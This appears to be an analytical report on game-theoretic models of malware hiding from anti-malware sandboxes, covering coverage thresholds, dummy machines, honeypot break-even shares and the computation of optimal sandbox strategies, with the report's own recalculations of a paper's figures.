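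Suppose the sandbox tests each program n times, and the malware decides independently each time whether to attack, with probability ρ. The probability that it hides in all n tests and then attacks a real machine is (1 − ρ)^n ρ. The malware's best attack probability falls to 1/(n + 1). With two tests it harms about 15% of machines, with three about 11%, and with nine about 4%. These figures are this report's calculations, not Sikdar and colleagues'. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point more generally in their 2026 study: if an agent misbehaves with any fixed probability, its chance of staying unnoticed falls exponentially with the number of tests.

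Malware that gets past the sandbox may also have more than one chance to attack, since it can start again every time the user switches the computer on. If it runs twice on the real machine after a single test, it can harm about 38% of machines. If it runs ten times, it can harm about 72% by attacking in roughly one run in five. The harm it can do depends only on the ratio of real runs to tests, so a developer has to test malware ten times to get back to protecting 75% of machines if it will run ten times on the real one. Malware that can carry useful information from one run to the next would do better still, since these figures assume that every run looks the same.

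On the other hand, a sandbox that catches malware saves only the machine it guards in the model, but in practice the anti-malware company can add the program to its list of known malware and block it on every other customer's computer. If a piece of malware attacks in half of all sandboxes, it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing through ten of them undetected. The list is less useful against malware whose code changes from copy to copy, but an author who wants to infect many machines would still have reason to attack less than half the time. The malware would then harm fewer than a quarter of the machines in a single run.

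## Why can a sandbox protect every defended machine when at most half are defended?

An anti-malware program that runs on at most half of all machines can protect every one of them if its sandboxes look like the undefended machines. Malware that hides in such a sandbox will also hide on the undefended machines, which are at least as numerous as the defended ones. The malware's author therefore does best by attacking everywhere. The sandboxes then catch the malware on every defended machine, but it harms every undefended one. Sikdar and colleagues proved this in the third theorem of their paper.

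Suppose an office has 40 laptops, all defended, and 60 desktops, all undefended. A program can tell a laptop from a desktop, but it can't tell one laptop from another or one desktop from another. The sandbox on each laptop imitates a desktop, and the malware's author knows this. Malware that attacks on desktops harms all 60 of them, but it also attacks in the sandboxes, which catch it before it reaches a laptop. Malware that does nothing on desktops and attacks on laptops gets past every sandbox and harms all 40 laptops. The author prefers 60 victims to 40, and any mixture of the two plans harms between 40 and 60 machines on average.

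Copying the host is the best strategy when every machine has the software, but it does worse here. If the sandboxes copied the laptops they guard, none would look like a desktop, so the malware could attack on desktops without risk and on laptops half the time. It would harm all 60 desktops and 10 laptops. If the sandboxes imitated laptops 40% of the time and desktops 60% of the time, matching the office's mix of machines, the malware would harm 4 laptops. Both results are calculated here from the payoff formulas. Malware that stays inactive to avoid detection gives up the most only when every sandbox looks like a desktop.

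The laptops are also safer than many of the machines that escape harm under full coverage, because the malware never gets onto them, but the harm falls on the 60 desktops instead.

### The proof

The developer uses the same probabilities on every machine, and sets them to match the undefended machines:

π_m = (e_m − d_m)/(1 − D)

Here e_m − d_m is the fraction of all machines that are of type m and undefended, and 1 − D is the fraction that are undefended of any type. Write a for the malware's average attack probability over the undefended machines and b for its average over the defended ones. Because the sandboxes have the same mix of types as the undefended machines, the malware also attacks in a sandbox with probability a. It harms an undefended machine with probability a, and a defended one with probability (1 − a)b, since it must first get past the sandbox. Its payoff is therefore

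u_M = (1 − D)a + D(1 − a)b

Since b is at most 1,

u_M ≤ (1 − D)a + D(1 − a)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 1 − D and D, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If D is at most one half, the larger is 1 − D, which is the payoff to malware that always attacks. Always attacking is therefore a best response. The sandboxes then catch the malware on every defended machine, and the developer's payoff is D, the highest possible.

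Sikdar and colleagues take a slightly longer route that also shows how much freedom the developer has. (Here too they write 1 − d_m where the argument needs e_m − d_m.) In their proof, malware does best to attack everywhere if, for every type m,

Dπ_m ≤ e_m − d_m

The left side is the number of sandboxes that look like type m, and the right side is the number of undefended machines of type m, both as fractions of all machines. So the developer must keep sandboxes from outnumbering undefended machines in any type. Adding the inequalities over all types gives D ≤ 1 − D, which means that at most half of the machines are defended. When D is well below one half, the developer can get the proportions somewhat wrong and still protect every defended machine.

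The result holds whether or not malware authors randomise, because their best plan is a fixed one. When D is below one half, it also holds however they choose between equally good plans, since under every best plan the malware attacks on every type that has undefended machines. At exactly one half there can be a tie. With 50 defended laptops and 50 undefended desktops, two plans each get the author 50 victims, and one of them harms every laptop, so a sandbox developer would want D to be somewhat below one half.

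For the condition that at most half of machines are defended, the relevant share is closer to the combined coverage of all sandboxing products than to one product's market share. The malware author needs easy alternative victims, and a computer running a rival company's sandbox isn't one.

### If the malware can try again

In the proof, malware that hides on an undefended machine permanently loses that machine. If the malware runs again on the same machine, it loses much less by hiding once.

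Take computers of a single type, and malware that runs once in the sandbox and twice on the real machine, hiding each time with probability q. It harms an undefended machine unless it hides on both runs. It harms a defended machine if it hides in the sandbox and then attacks at least once. The fraction of all machines harmed is

(1 − q²)(1 − D + Dq)

With D at 40%, the malware does best to hide about 26% of the time. Hiding raises the share of all machines it harms from 60% to 66% and lowers the share of defended machines that escape from 100% to about 75%. At lower coverage, a larger share of defended machines escapes, about 95% at D = 10%, but never all of them. A small chance of hiding makes the malware miss very few undefended machines, because it has to hide twice in a row to miss one, while hiding once in a sandbox lets it reach a defended machine.

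The developer can restore full protection for any D up to one half by testing more often. If the sandbox also runs the program twice, the last q in the formula becomes q², and the calculation is the same as for a single test and a single run. In general, the sandbox has to test a program at least as many times as it will run on the real machine. These results are this report's own calculations and, like the earlier figures for repeated runs, assume that every run looks the same to the malware.

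The theorem's most demanding assumption, after perfect disguise, is probably that the malware runs only once on the real machine. This fits malware that has one chance, such as a program in an attachment that runs only when someone opens it, but it doesn't fit well when malware can wait for months.

### An example with three types

Sikdar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three types of machine. Type A makes up 10% of all machines, B 20% and C 70%. The anti-malware program runs on 70% of the A and B machines and 30% of the C machines. The defended A, B and C machines are therefore 7%, 14% and 21% of all machines, so D, their total, is 42%. The undefended A, B and C machines are 3%, 6% and 49% of all machines, a total of 58%.

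The paper compares two strategies, matching the undefended machines and matching all machines. The table adds two others that a developer might consider. All its figures were calculated for this report from the payoff formulas.

| What the sandboxes imitate | Sandboxes of type A, B, C | Malware's attack probability on A and B (always attacks on C) | Defended machines protected | All machines harmed |
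|---|---|---|---|---|
| The undefended machines | 5%, 10%, 84% | 1 | 100% | 58.0% |
| All machines | 10%, 20%, 70% | 5/7 | 92.7% | 58.5% |
| The host machine | Same as the host | 5/7 | 89.8% | 59.7% |
| The defended machines | 17%, 33%, 50% | 3/7 | 79.6% | 61.4% |

When the sandboxes match all machines, sandboxes that look like A make up 4.2% of all machines and undefended A machines make up 3%. For B the figures are 8.4% and 6%. A malware author who attacks on these types therefore loses more in the sandboxes than they gain from the undefended machines, and does better by hiding on these types some of the time. On C the undefended machines easily outnumber the sandboxes, so the malware always attacks.

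The best attack probability on A and B is 5/7, so the malware hides there two times in seven. It gets past a sandbox only if the sandbox imitates A or B, which happens 30% of the time, and the malware hides, so its chance of getting past is about 8.6%. Sikdar and colleagues conclude that 92.2% of the defended machines escape, but they assume that 30% of the defended machines are of types A and B, which is the proportion among all machines. The correct proportion is half, because the program is more common on A and B, and this raises the share that escape to 92.7%.

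The list of values for the example also contains misprints. The defended share of C should be 0.21, not 0.49, and the values for sandboxes of types A and B should be 0.042 and 0.084, not 0.42 and 0.84. The equations that follow use the correct values, so the misprints don't affect the 5/7.

Imitating its own customers is the worst of the four strategies here for a company, even though it knows their computers best. The defended machines include many As and Bs, so most sandboxes of those types have no matching undefended machines, and the malware loses little by hiding there.

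Every sandbox could instead imitate C, which is easier than any of these strategies and also gives full protection (worked out here from the paper's condition). This works because undefended C machines make up 49% of the total, more than all the defended machines together. The developer would not need to randomise or take a census. It would only need to know one common kind of computer whose undefended examples outnumber all the machines it defends.

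The author gains little from the plan in the second row. Hiding on A and B two times in seven would harm 58.5% of machines, compared with 58.0% for attacking everywhere. An author who did not work out the best response would probably attack everywhere, and the malware would then be caught on every defended machine, whatever the sandboxes imitated.

### What happens above one half

When every computer looks the same, the share of machines harmed is the attack probability times the chance that a sandbox did not catch the malware first:

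ρ(1 − Dρ)

If D is at least one half, the malware's overall chance of doing harm is largest at ρ = 1/(2D), where it equals 1/(4D). At that ρ, a defended machine is safe with probability 1 − ρ + ρ², and the malware harms an undefended machine with probability ρ. The table gives the results, calculated for this report.

| Coverage (D) | Attack probability, and share of undefended machines harmed | Defended machines protected | All machines harmed |
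|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 41.7% |
| 75% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

As coverage rises above half, each defended machine is less well protected, but the malware harms fewer machines overall. Someone who wanted the fewest victims would therefore choose full coverage, where the malware harms a quarter of all machines. At half coverage, the sandbox protects every defended machine, but the malware harms half of all machines.

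Once half of all machines are defended, each new customer makes existing customers less safe and the remaining undefended machines safer, because the malware hides more often. The developer still has reason to keep selling, because its payoff, the fraction of all machines that are defended and escape the malware, rises from 50% at half coverage to 51.7%, 58.3% and finally 75% as coverage grows.

The last column also gives the minimum share of machines harmed when there are many types of computer. If at least half of machines are defended, no sandbox strategy can bring that share below 1/(4D), because the malware author can use the same attack probability on every type, as with full coverage. If fewer than half are defended, the minimum is 1 − D, because malware that always attacks harms every undefended machine. A sandbox that matches the undefended machines reaches this minimum, so when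 at most half of machines are defended, matching is the best strategy for the public as well as for the company.

### A cliff just past the halfway point

When there are several types of machine, having sandboxes imitate the undefended ones can suddenly stop working once more than half the machines are defended. Suppose the office now has 51 defended laptops and 49 undefended desktops, and every sandbox still imitates a desktop. Malware that attacks on desktops harms 49 machines, while malware that hides on desktops and attacks on laptops harms 51. The malware's author therefore chooses to attack on laptops, and the sandboxes go from protecting every laptop to protecting none.

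A small change repairs most of the damage. If 4% of the sandboxes imitate laptops, malware that hides on desktops and attacks on laptops harms slightly fewer than 49 machines, because those sandboxes catch it. Malware that attacks on desktops and tosses a coin on laptops harms all 49 desktops and, on average, half a laptop. The author now prefers the second plan, and 99% of the laptops are safe. (These figures, and the others for this office, are worked out here.)

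The developer could imitate laptops as little as about 3.1% of the time and protect slightly more of them. At that point, however, the malware author does equally well with either plan, and one of the plans harms nearly every laptop. The exact solution assumes the author then picks the plan that is better for the developer, so a cautious developer would imitate laptops slightly more often than the solution recommends.

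Sikdar and colleagues offer a shortcut for cases like this, where the program runs on only one type of machine. It considers only strategies that imitate each type either always or never, because they argue that the developer's payoff is linear in π and so must be highest at an extreme. Here the shortcut would choose to always copy the laptops, which protects 75% of them. But the payoff is linear only while the malware's plan stays the same, and the shortcut misses the best strategy, which is at the point where that plan changes.

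Variety among computers can help the developer but increase the total harm. With 60 defended laptops and 40 undefended desktops, the best strategy protects about 93% of the laptops, compared with 86% if all the computers looked alike. But the malware harms 44% of all the machines instead of 41.7%, because it attacks every desktop.

### Computing the best strategy

Sikdar and colleagues call the general case between half and full coverage "hard". No simple formula is known for it, so they compute the answer numerically.

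The first step is to find the malware's best response to a given π. For each type m, the malware's gain from attacking slightly more often is

L_m = e_m − d_m Σ_l π_l ρ_l − π_m Σ_l d_l ρ_l

The first term is the number of machines of type m. The second subtracts the defended machines of that type on which a sandbox would already have caught the malware. The third subtracts the defended machines of every type that the malware loses because it reveals itself more often in sandboxes of type m. In its best response, the malware always hides on type m, always attacks there, or attacks with some probability in between. The last is possible only if L_m is zero.

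Each type has three possibilities, so n types give 3ⁿ patterns. Leaving out the one in which the malware hides everywhere and harms nothing gives 3ⁿ − 1, which is 8 for two types, 59,048 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For a fixed π, each pattern is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. The malware's best response is the valid solution with the highest payoff.

The developer also has to choose π, so the equations now multiply unknowns together. This makes the problem a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), in which both the expression to optimize and the conditions are quadratic. The developer's payoff, however, multiplies three unknowns. Park and Boyd (2017), in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, describe the standard remedy for this, which is to introduce a new unknown for the product of two others and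 add a condition that sets it equal to that product.

Sikdar and colleagues' algorithm solves one such program for each pattern, finding the best π and ρ that fit it. It then holds π fixed and checks whether the malware could do better by abandoning the pattern. If so, it discards the solution. From the remaining solutions, it picks the one with the highest payoff for the developer.

QCQPs are easy to solve when they are convex, which roughly means that the landscape has a single peak and a search that always climbs will reach it. The sandbox game's programs are not convex, so a search can stop on a lower peak. Park and Boyd note that QCQPs are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly. They also note that the time exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Solving time can rise sharply even among small problems. *Solving the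 Heilbronn Triangle Problem using Global Optimization Methods* (2025) concerns a different non-convex problem, placing points in a square so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. One commercial solver took 4.5 seconds for five points and 468 seconds for six. Another took nearly five minutes for five points and had not finished six after a day.

Sikdar and colleagues therefore used an approximate method of Park and Boyd's, which picks a starting point and then improves it step by step. For each program they tried ten random starting points and kept the best result. The improving step, known as ADMM, gives each condition its own copy of the unknowns, adjusts each copy to satisfy its condition, and repeatedly moves the copies closer together. Park and Boyd warn that ADMM is only a rule of thumb for non-convex problems and can cycle forever even on very small ones.

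### How well simple rules do

Sikdar and colleagues tested whether a developer needs the algorithm by comparing it with several simple rules in 1,000 random settings, each with two types of machine and coverage between one half and full. The rules included imitating each type in proportion to its share of all machines, imitating each type in proportion to its share of the defended machines, always imitating the most common type, and imitating every type equally often. The malware always made its best response.

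The simulations also include a brute-force search for the true optimum, which tries every strategy for both players in steps of 0.01. With two types, this means about 50 million combinations if the developer may also leave some machines without a sandbox. A third type would raise that to about 180 billion, which helps explain why the simulations stop at two. Both counts are this report's own calculations.

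Imitating all machines in proportion came close to the brute-force optimum on average. It did at least as well as the other simple rules fairly consistently, and it beat the algorithm in 31% of settings. The algorithm is supposed to find the best strategy, so this result partly reflects the limits of its solver, which sometimes found no acceptable solution. The exact figure, 31.023%, is not a possible share of 1,000 settings, so the comparison must cover a different number of settings, perhaps because it leaves out those failures.

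Park and Boyd's tests also suggest caution about the solver. In a radio-engineering problem where lower scores are better, ADMM reached 7.84 from ten random starting points, while the best method they tried reached 1.30. That problem had 100 unknowns, far more than a sandbox game with two types, but Sikdar and colleagues also used ADMM with random starts. Repeating their simulations would take some trouble because, as of August 2018, the software package, cvxgrp's *QCQP*, worked only with an outdated version of the modelling software it depends on.

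Individual cases can also be worse than the average. In the office with 51 defended laptops and 49 undefended desktops, imitating all machines in proportion protects 87% of the laptops, while the best strategy protects 99%. Random settings will seldom be this lopsided, but a real one might be, for example if a product runs on one company's standard laptops and almost nothing else.

Sikdar and colleagues suggest that a developer who does not know what the world's computers look like should imitate the defended machines, a strategy that also did well on average in these settings. As coverage approaches 100%, the defended machines become nearly the whole population, so imitating them becomes nearly the same as imitating all machines. Below one half, as the example with three types shows, imitating the defended machines can do much worse than matching the undefended ones, so a company that relies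 on its own customer records would need to know whether its coverage is above or below one half.

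## How many dummy machines are needed, and do they work on an attacker who knows about them?

A company whose sandboxes cover more than half of its computers can lower coverage to one half by adding dummy machines, and it never needs more than one per real computer. But the dummies help only if the malware's author gains something by attacking one, or believes they do. An author who knows that the dummies are worthless does best by attacking exactly as often as if there were none.

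Sikdar and colleagues briefly suggest adding dummy machines after their third theorem, which guarantees full protection when at most half of all machines are defended. A company could meet that condition by removing the software from some of its computers, but that would harm the people who use them. Adding undefended machines that nobody uses also lowers the defended fraction. The paper doesn't say how many dummies this takes or what a malware author who knew about them would do, so the calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own, based on the paper's model.

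### Counting the dummies

Let N be the number of real machines, δ the share of them that are defended, and K the number of dummies. Coverage is then

D = δN/(N + K)

which is at most one half when

K ≥ (2δ − 1)N

In other words, there must be at least as many undefended machines, real and dummy together, as defended ones. An office with 100 computers, 80 of them defended, has 20 undefended machines and needs 60 dummies. If it defends all 100, it needs 100 dummies. Each extra computer it defends requires two more dummies, because there is one more defended machine to match and one fewer undefended machine.

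The dummies also have to be of the right types, because sandboxes of any type must not outnumber undefended machines of that type. The simplest way to ensure this is to add a dummy of the same type for every defended computer and have every sandbox copy its host. The malware's best response is then to attack everywhere, and the developer doesn't need to know how many computers of each type exist.

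N is the number of machines the malware's author hopes to reach, and these may not all belong to the company. A hundred dummies can matter a great deal against malware written to get into one office, but they make no difference against malware that spreads worldwide. If there were a billion computers and 60% had sandboxes, it would take 200 million dummies to bring coverage down to one half.

Dummies protect defended computers partly by shifting harm to undefended ones. Suppose the office's computers all look alike and 80 of the 100 are defended. Without dummies, the malware's best attack probability is 62.5%, and it harms about 19 defended computers and 12 or 13 undefended ones. With 60 dummies, it always attacks, so it harms no defended computers but all 20 undefended ones. The total harmed falls from about 31 to 20.

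All of this assumes that the malware runs only once on the real machine. If it runs twice after a single sandbox test, one dummy per computer raises the protected share in a fully defended office only from about 62% to about 70%. Nine per computer would raise it to about 95%.

### What a virtual decoy costs

The decoys that need the least computing power imitate only a computer's replies to network traffic. Provos ran Honeyd on a PC with a 1.1 GHz processor, modest hardware even in 2004. The time to handle a packet of data rose only from 0.022 to 0.032 milliseconds as the number of simulated computers went from 1,000 to 250,000. Nmap, a tool that identifies a computer's operating system from outside, identified 555 of 600 simulated systems exactly as intended. But these decoys have no complete operating system, so malware can't run on them. An attacker who scans a network to estimate how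 many victims it holds might count them, but one who relies on malware reporting back from each infected computer would not.

Vrable, Ma and colleagues (2005), in *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm*, built decoys that were complete virtual machines. Each started as a copy of one prepared machine and used extra memory only for the parts that later changed. On a server with 2 GB of memory, 116 copies of a 128 MB machine took up 98 MB in total. A software limit stopped the test there, and the researchers estimated that the server had enough memory for about 1,500 copies. They also created each machine only when someone contacted its address and deleted it soon afterwards, which let a handful of servers stand in for more than 64,000 addresses. The prototype ran only Linux and still crashed. A dummy has to last longer than this for malware to settle on it,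 so the estimate of 1,500 is a better guide to how much hardware dummies need than the 64,000 addresses.

Modern servers are far larger, though operating systems also demand more. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains AI systems to use computers. One of its servers can host up to 800 microVMs, which are slimmed-down virtual machines. If the office's 60 dummies were microVMs, they would take up less than a tenth of one server. However, microVMs run Linux, and an office dummy would usually need a complete commercial operating system. The researchers report that virtual machines of that kind use the most resources. Each server has roughly 1.5 TB of memory, so if a dummy took 4 GB and shared none of it, there would still be room for nearly 400.

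Renting separate machines costs more but remains affordable. *Chameleon* (2026) describes a honeypot controlled by a small language model, which it says costs $17 a month to run on a cloud machine with one processor core and 4 GB of memory. A hundred such machines would cost $1,700 a month, before any licences for commercial software. The paper compares its $17 with about $8,333 a month for an entry-level commercial deception platform, but that price covers a whole company, so the comparison overstates the saving.

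Costs rise when a decoy has to respond convincingly to an intruder. In *AgentSnare* (2026), a language model invents decoys as an attacking AI agent explores a website. A session costs between $0.72 and $3.61 with leading commercial models, and handling 32 simultaneous attacks would cost $81 to $485 an hour. Running a small model on the defender's own hardware avoids those fees. A dummy machine can be counted as a victim without such responses, but it might need them to stay convincing to an intruder who looks around.

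Whether the dummies are worth the money depends on the alternatives. If all 100 of the office's computers are defended, 100 dummies save at most 25 computers from each new piece of malware, or one for every four dummies. The office could instead use the computing power to test each program more often. Three independent tests would reduce the harm to the 11% calculated earlier without having to deceive the attacker, but the user would wait longer for each new program to open.

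### Can a cheap copy pass for a used computer?

Virtual dummies take little memory to copy because they are nearly identical, whereas real computers differ from one another. The earlier figure of about 93% for telling sandboxes from real computers by signs of wear comes from *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017), which compared 270 real users' computers with the sandboxes of 16 vendors. A freshly made dummy would presumably be detected the same way, since nobody has used it either. Giving each dummy its own history could make it look used, but on a server that shares memory between copies, this also reduces the memory saved.

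Miramirkhani and colleagues propose two remedies but tried neither. One is to clone a computer that somebody uses. The clone has real wear, but the defender must remove all private information without removing the wear, and the clone looks more out of date over time. The other is to imitate a user's activity on a new system, which raises no privacy problem but may not produce realistic traces.

Language models might make the second remedy more convincing. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (Newsham, Hyland and Prince, 2025) describes software that plans an office worker's day and carries it out on a decoy, for instance by typing a document at human speed with occasional mistakes. The experiments tested whether instructions to adopt different personalities changed the schedules, so they do not show whether the software would fool malware or a human intruder.

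A convincing dummy also has to be somewhere the malware will go. Desktops without mailboxes won't receive malicious email attachments, however many of them there are. Vrable and colleagues note that a decoy for catching email viruses needs an email address, a program that opens messages as a careless user would, and real people who have added it to their address books.

If the dummies resemble the sandboxes more than they resemble the real computers, the scheme can fail. Suppose an office has 100 well-used laptops, all defended, and both the sandboxes and 110 dummies look unused. A malware author who counts each dummy as a full victim will have the malware attack machines that look unused, because 110 victims are better than 100. The sandboxes then detect the malware, and every laptop is protected. But if the author values a dummy at nine-tenths of a laptop, the 110 dummies are worth only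 99 laptops. The malware then behaves harmlessly on every machine that looks unused, so the sandboxes miss it and it harms all 100 laptops.

### What a dummy is worth to the author

How well even perfect dummies work depends on how much the malware's author values a successful attack on a dummy. Let k be the number of dummies per real machine and w the value to the author of a successful attack on a dummy, where a successful attack on a real machine is worth 1. Sikdar and colleagues' theorem counts any undefended machine that the malware attacks as a full success, so it assumes that w is 1.

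Suppose that the real machines, the sandboxes and the dummies all look alike. For each real machine, the author expects to gain (1 − δ)ρ from undefended computers, δ(1 − ρ)ρ from defended ones and kwρ from dummies. Together these make

(1 + kw)ρ − δρ²

which is largest at

ρ = (1 + kw)/(2δ)

The malware always attacks if the formula gives a number above 1 and never attacks if it gives a number below 0. As before, a defended machine escapes harm with probability 1 − ρ + ρ². The table shows the results for an office that defends every computer and has one dummy machine per computer.

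| Worth of a dummy (w) | Attack probability, and share of computers where the sandbox catches the malware | Malware gets through but does not attack | Computers harmed | Computers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.25% | 18.75% | 81.25% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 56.25% | 18.75% | 81.25% |
| −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When a dummy is worth as much as a real computer, the theorem holds and the malware always attacks. A dummy worth half as much still encourages attacks, but one per computer is no longer enough. Full protection takes at least (2δ − 1)/w dummies per real machine, where w is a dummy's value relative to a real computer's. An office that defends every computer (δ = 1) therefore needs two dummies for each if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.1. If dummies are cheap, adding more can make up for their low value, as long as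 that value is above zero.

When a dummy is worth nothing, kw is zero for any k, so the attack probability is the same as without dummies. This holds even if the malware's author cannot tell which machines are dummies. The malware loses nothing by attacking a dummy or by hiding on one, so only the real computers affect the decision.

The malware's author has more reason to make it hide if he loses something when it attacks a dummy. No computer suffers harm at either w = 1 or w = −1. At w = 1 the sandboxes have blocked the malware everywhere, while at w = −1 the anti-malware program has approved it on every computer, where it sits without attacking. If the office later switched off its dummies and the author found out, an updated version could attack every computer.

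These effects can cancel out. Suppose the office has 50 dummies and 50 honeypots. The malware's author would gain as much from attacking a dummy as from attacking a real computer, and would lose the same amount by attacking a honeypot. If all the machines look alike, the malware attacks half the time and the protected share returns to 75%. A company that wants malware to attack in its sandboxes should therefore be wary of advertising that its network contains many traps.

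In this one-type model, however, dummies never increase the total number of real computers harmed. Without dummies, the malware author already chooses the attack probability that harms the most real computers, so changing that probability cannot increase the harm.

The case of a malware author who suspects dummies but doesn't know how many there are falls between the rows. If the author thinks half of the 100 apparent extra victims are real, they expect attacking one to be worth 0.5 on average. The malware then attacks three times in four, and the office protects about 81% of its computers until the author learns more.

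### When a dummy is worth attacking

Some attackers would gain from a dummy even if they knew what it was. Vrable and colleagues describe a criminal economy in which attackers use, resell or lease hundreds of thousands of infected computers. Someone who sells infected computers by the thousand could be paid for a dummy just as for a real one. An attacker who wants computing power, or network addresses from which to send junk email, can also use a computer that has no real user.

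However, the defender would have to supply what the attacker wants, and dummies that did useful work for an attacker would be fewer and cost more. Each DeepSeek server can hold 800 microVMs partly because each microVM is idle most of the time. With about 190 processor cores per server, each microVM would have about a quarter of a core if all of them worked at once.

Giving an attacker network access is worse, because an infected dummy that can reach other people's computers can harm them. Vrable and colleagues warn that a large group of dummies could speed up the spread of a worm, and that whoever runs them might be liable. They therefore put all their dummies behind a gateway that controls outgoing traffic. But cutting a dummy off makes it less useful to an attacker who wants to send junk email, and an attacker can notice that the messages don't get out.

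A decoy that only looks valuable is usually cheaper to offer than one that is. Provos set up decoys that looked like mail servers that would forward anyone's messages, and diverted everything they received to a spam filter. Spammers sent them more than six million emails from over 1,500 network addresses. Provos did not intend to deliver any of this mail, so the decoys were worth nothing to the spammers.

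Such mistakes are likely to last longest when the malware author judges success by the number of infected computers. An author who steals passwords has a better test, since passwords taken from a dummy open no accounts. After enough failures, this author will value dummies at close to zero, and the protection will fall back towards 75%. In AgentSnare's tests, AI agents that knew about decoys became more cautious about reporting success but still could not escape them, which suggests that knowledge does not always help attackers so quickly.

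### When a dummy costs the attacker something

A dummy has negative value to an attacker if attacking it harms their other plans. If the defender monitors the dummies, making them honeypots, a single attack on one can lead the anti-malware company to block the malware on every customer's computer.

The formula treats this loss as the same for each dummy, which is only roughly right. The first capture may expose the malware everywhere, while later ones add little. With many watched dummies, even rare attacks are risky for the author, since malware that attacks one time in twenty has a more than 99% chance of attacking on at least one of 100 dummies. An author who fears exposure may therefore hide much more than the table suggests, or may try to do as much harm as possible before the company reacts.

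A dummy can also waste an attacker's resources. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) describe ranDecepter, a system that isolates ransomware and makes it store fake encryption keys for many nonexistent victims. This uses up the criminals' storage, and they lose time sorting real victims from fake ones.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write an attacker's payoff as U = pqV − C, where p is the perceived chance of reaching the target, q is how authentic and useful the attacker thinks the result is (from 0 to 1), V is what the target is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of the attack. The attack is attractive while U is above zero. Criminals who attack thousands of computers at random expect little from each, so a small cost or a little doubt can deter them. An attacker after a specific target, such as a spy who needs one particular document, may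 value it so highly that no affordable decoy would deter them.

They also note that a defender has to choose between wasting an attacker's time and deterring the attack. A decoy meant to waste time must keep looking valuable, while one meant to deter must make the whole attack look not worth making.

### What the model leaves out

Sikdar and colleagues leave several limits of their model to future work, and each affects the case for dummies. The model assigns no cost to sandboxes or dummies. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) includes the cost of honeypots. In its simulations, more expensive honeypots reduce the defender's payoff because they take resources from other defences, but they hardly change the attacker's payoff. If the same is true of dummies, a company should compare them with the other protection it could buy.

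The model also assumes that the developer knows how common each type of machine is and what share is defended. Having one dummy per defended computer avoids the need to know δ, but uses more dummies than necessary when many computers are undefended.

The most troublesome assumption is that the attacker observes the developer's strategy perfectly. For sandboxes this is cautious, because it gives the attacker every advantage. But the dummy proposal works only if the same attacker sees exactly how the sandboxes work and still mistakes simulated computers for victims. This might hold for a while if one company quietly set up its own dummies. If an anti-malware product created them automatically for every customer, an attacker could learn about them by buying a copy.

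## What share of honeypots makes an attack not worth making?

An attacker who can't tell honeypots from real machines loses money on average once honeypots exceed a certain share of the machines. That share depends mostly on how much a honeypot costs the attacker. If the attacker loses as much on a honeypot as they gain from a real machine, the share is one half. If they lose a tenth as much, the defender needs ten honeypots for every real machine.

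### The break-even share

Suppose an attacker gains g from a real machine, loses l on a honeypot, and spends c on every attempt. If a share s of the machines are honeypots and all the machines look alike, attacking one at random brings in, on average,

(1 − s)g − sl − c

This is negative when

s > (g − c)/(g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, which corresponds to (g − c)/(l + c) honeypots for every real machine. The table gives examples with g set at 100.

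| Loss on a honeypot (l) | Cost per attempt (c) | Break-even share | Honeypots per real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 91% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 0 | 20 | 80% | 4 |

When attempts cost nothing (c = 0), the break-even share depends only on the ratio of l to g. A spy who risks a rare break-in method worth 1,000 to reach a document worth 10,000 is as hard to deter as a thief who risks 10 to gain 100. If l is also zero, the break-even share is 100%, so no number of honeypots can deter the attacker.

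The cost per attempt includes what the attacker could have earned elsewhere in the same time. *Fake Honeypots* points out that honeypots are a small minority of the world's machines, so an attacker who finds one would do better to attack other machines. In the fourth row, the 50 might be what an attacker expects to make from an hour on another company's network. That halves the share of honeypots needed, but the other company then suffers the attack.

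The same break-even share applies to an attacker who moves through a large network until a honeypot exposes them. If g and l are both 100 and a quarter of the machines are honeypots, the attacker gains an average of 50 per attack and 200 over the whole campaign. Both figures fall to zero when half the machines are honeypots. These are this report's own calculations. The rule would change if exposure also made the attacker lose everything gained so far, because l would then grow as the campaign went on.

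The attacker's decision depends on what share of machines they believe are honeypots, which may not be the true share. A company that secretly installs hundreds of honeypots deters nobody until attackers hear of them, and a false rumour of honeypots might protect a company that has none.

### The same condition in the sandbox game

As shown in the previous section, dummy machines can make malware facing sandboxes hide on every machine if the attacker suffers a loss on each dummy. If that loss is l, a real machine is worth g, and there are k dummies per real machine, this happens when kl ≥ g. The break-even rule gives the same condition when c = 0, since it then requires g/l honeypots per real machine.

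Sandboxes don't affect this condition, because malware that almost never attacks almost never gives itself away in one. They do make attacks less frequent when there are fewer decoys. Suppose every computer in an office is defended, there is one decoy for every two computers, and the attacker loses as much by attacking a decoy as it gains by attacking a real computer. Without sandboxes, the attacker would attack every time, because two machines in three are real. With sandboxes, the malware attacks only a quarter of the time (from the formula in the previous section). So as a defender adds decoys, malware that faces sandboxes attacks less and less often, while an attacker who faces only honeypots attacks every time until the break-even share and then stops.

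### Choosing how each machine looks

A defender can also disguise a honeypot as an ordinary server, or an ordinary server as a honeypot. Game theorists study this with signalling games, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message that may or may not reveal it. Here the defender knows which machines are honeypots, and the message is how each machine looks. The attacker sees the machine, judges how likely it is to be a honeypot, and then attacks or leaves.

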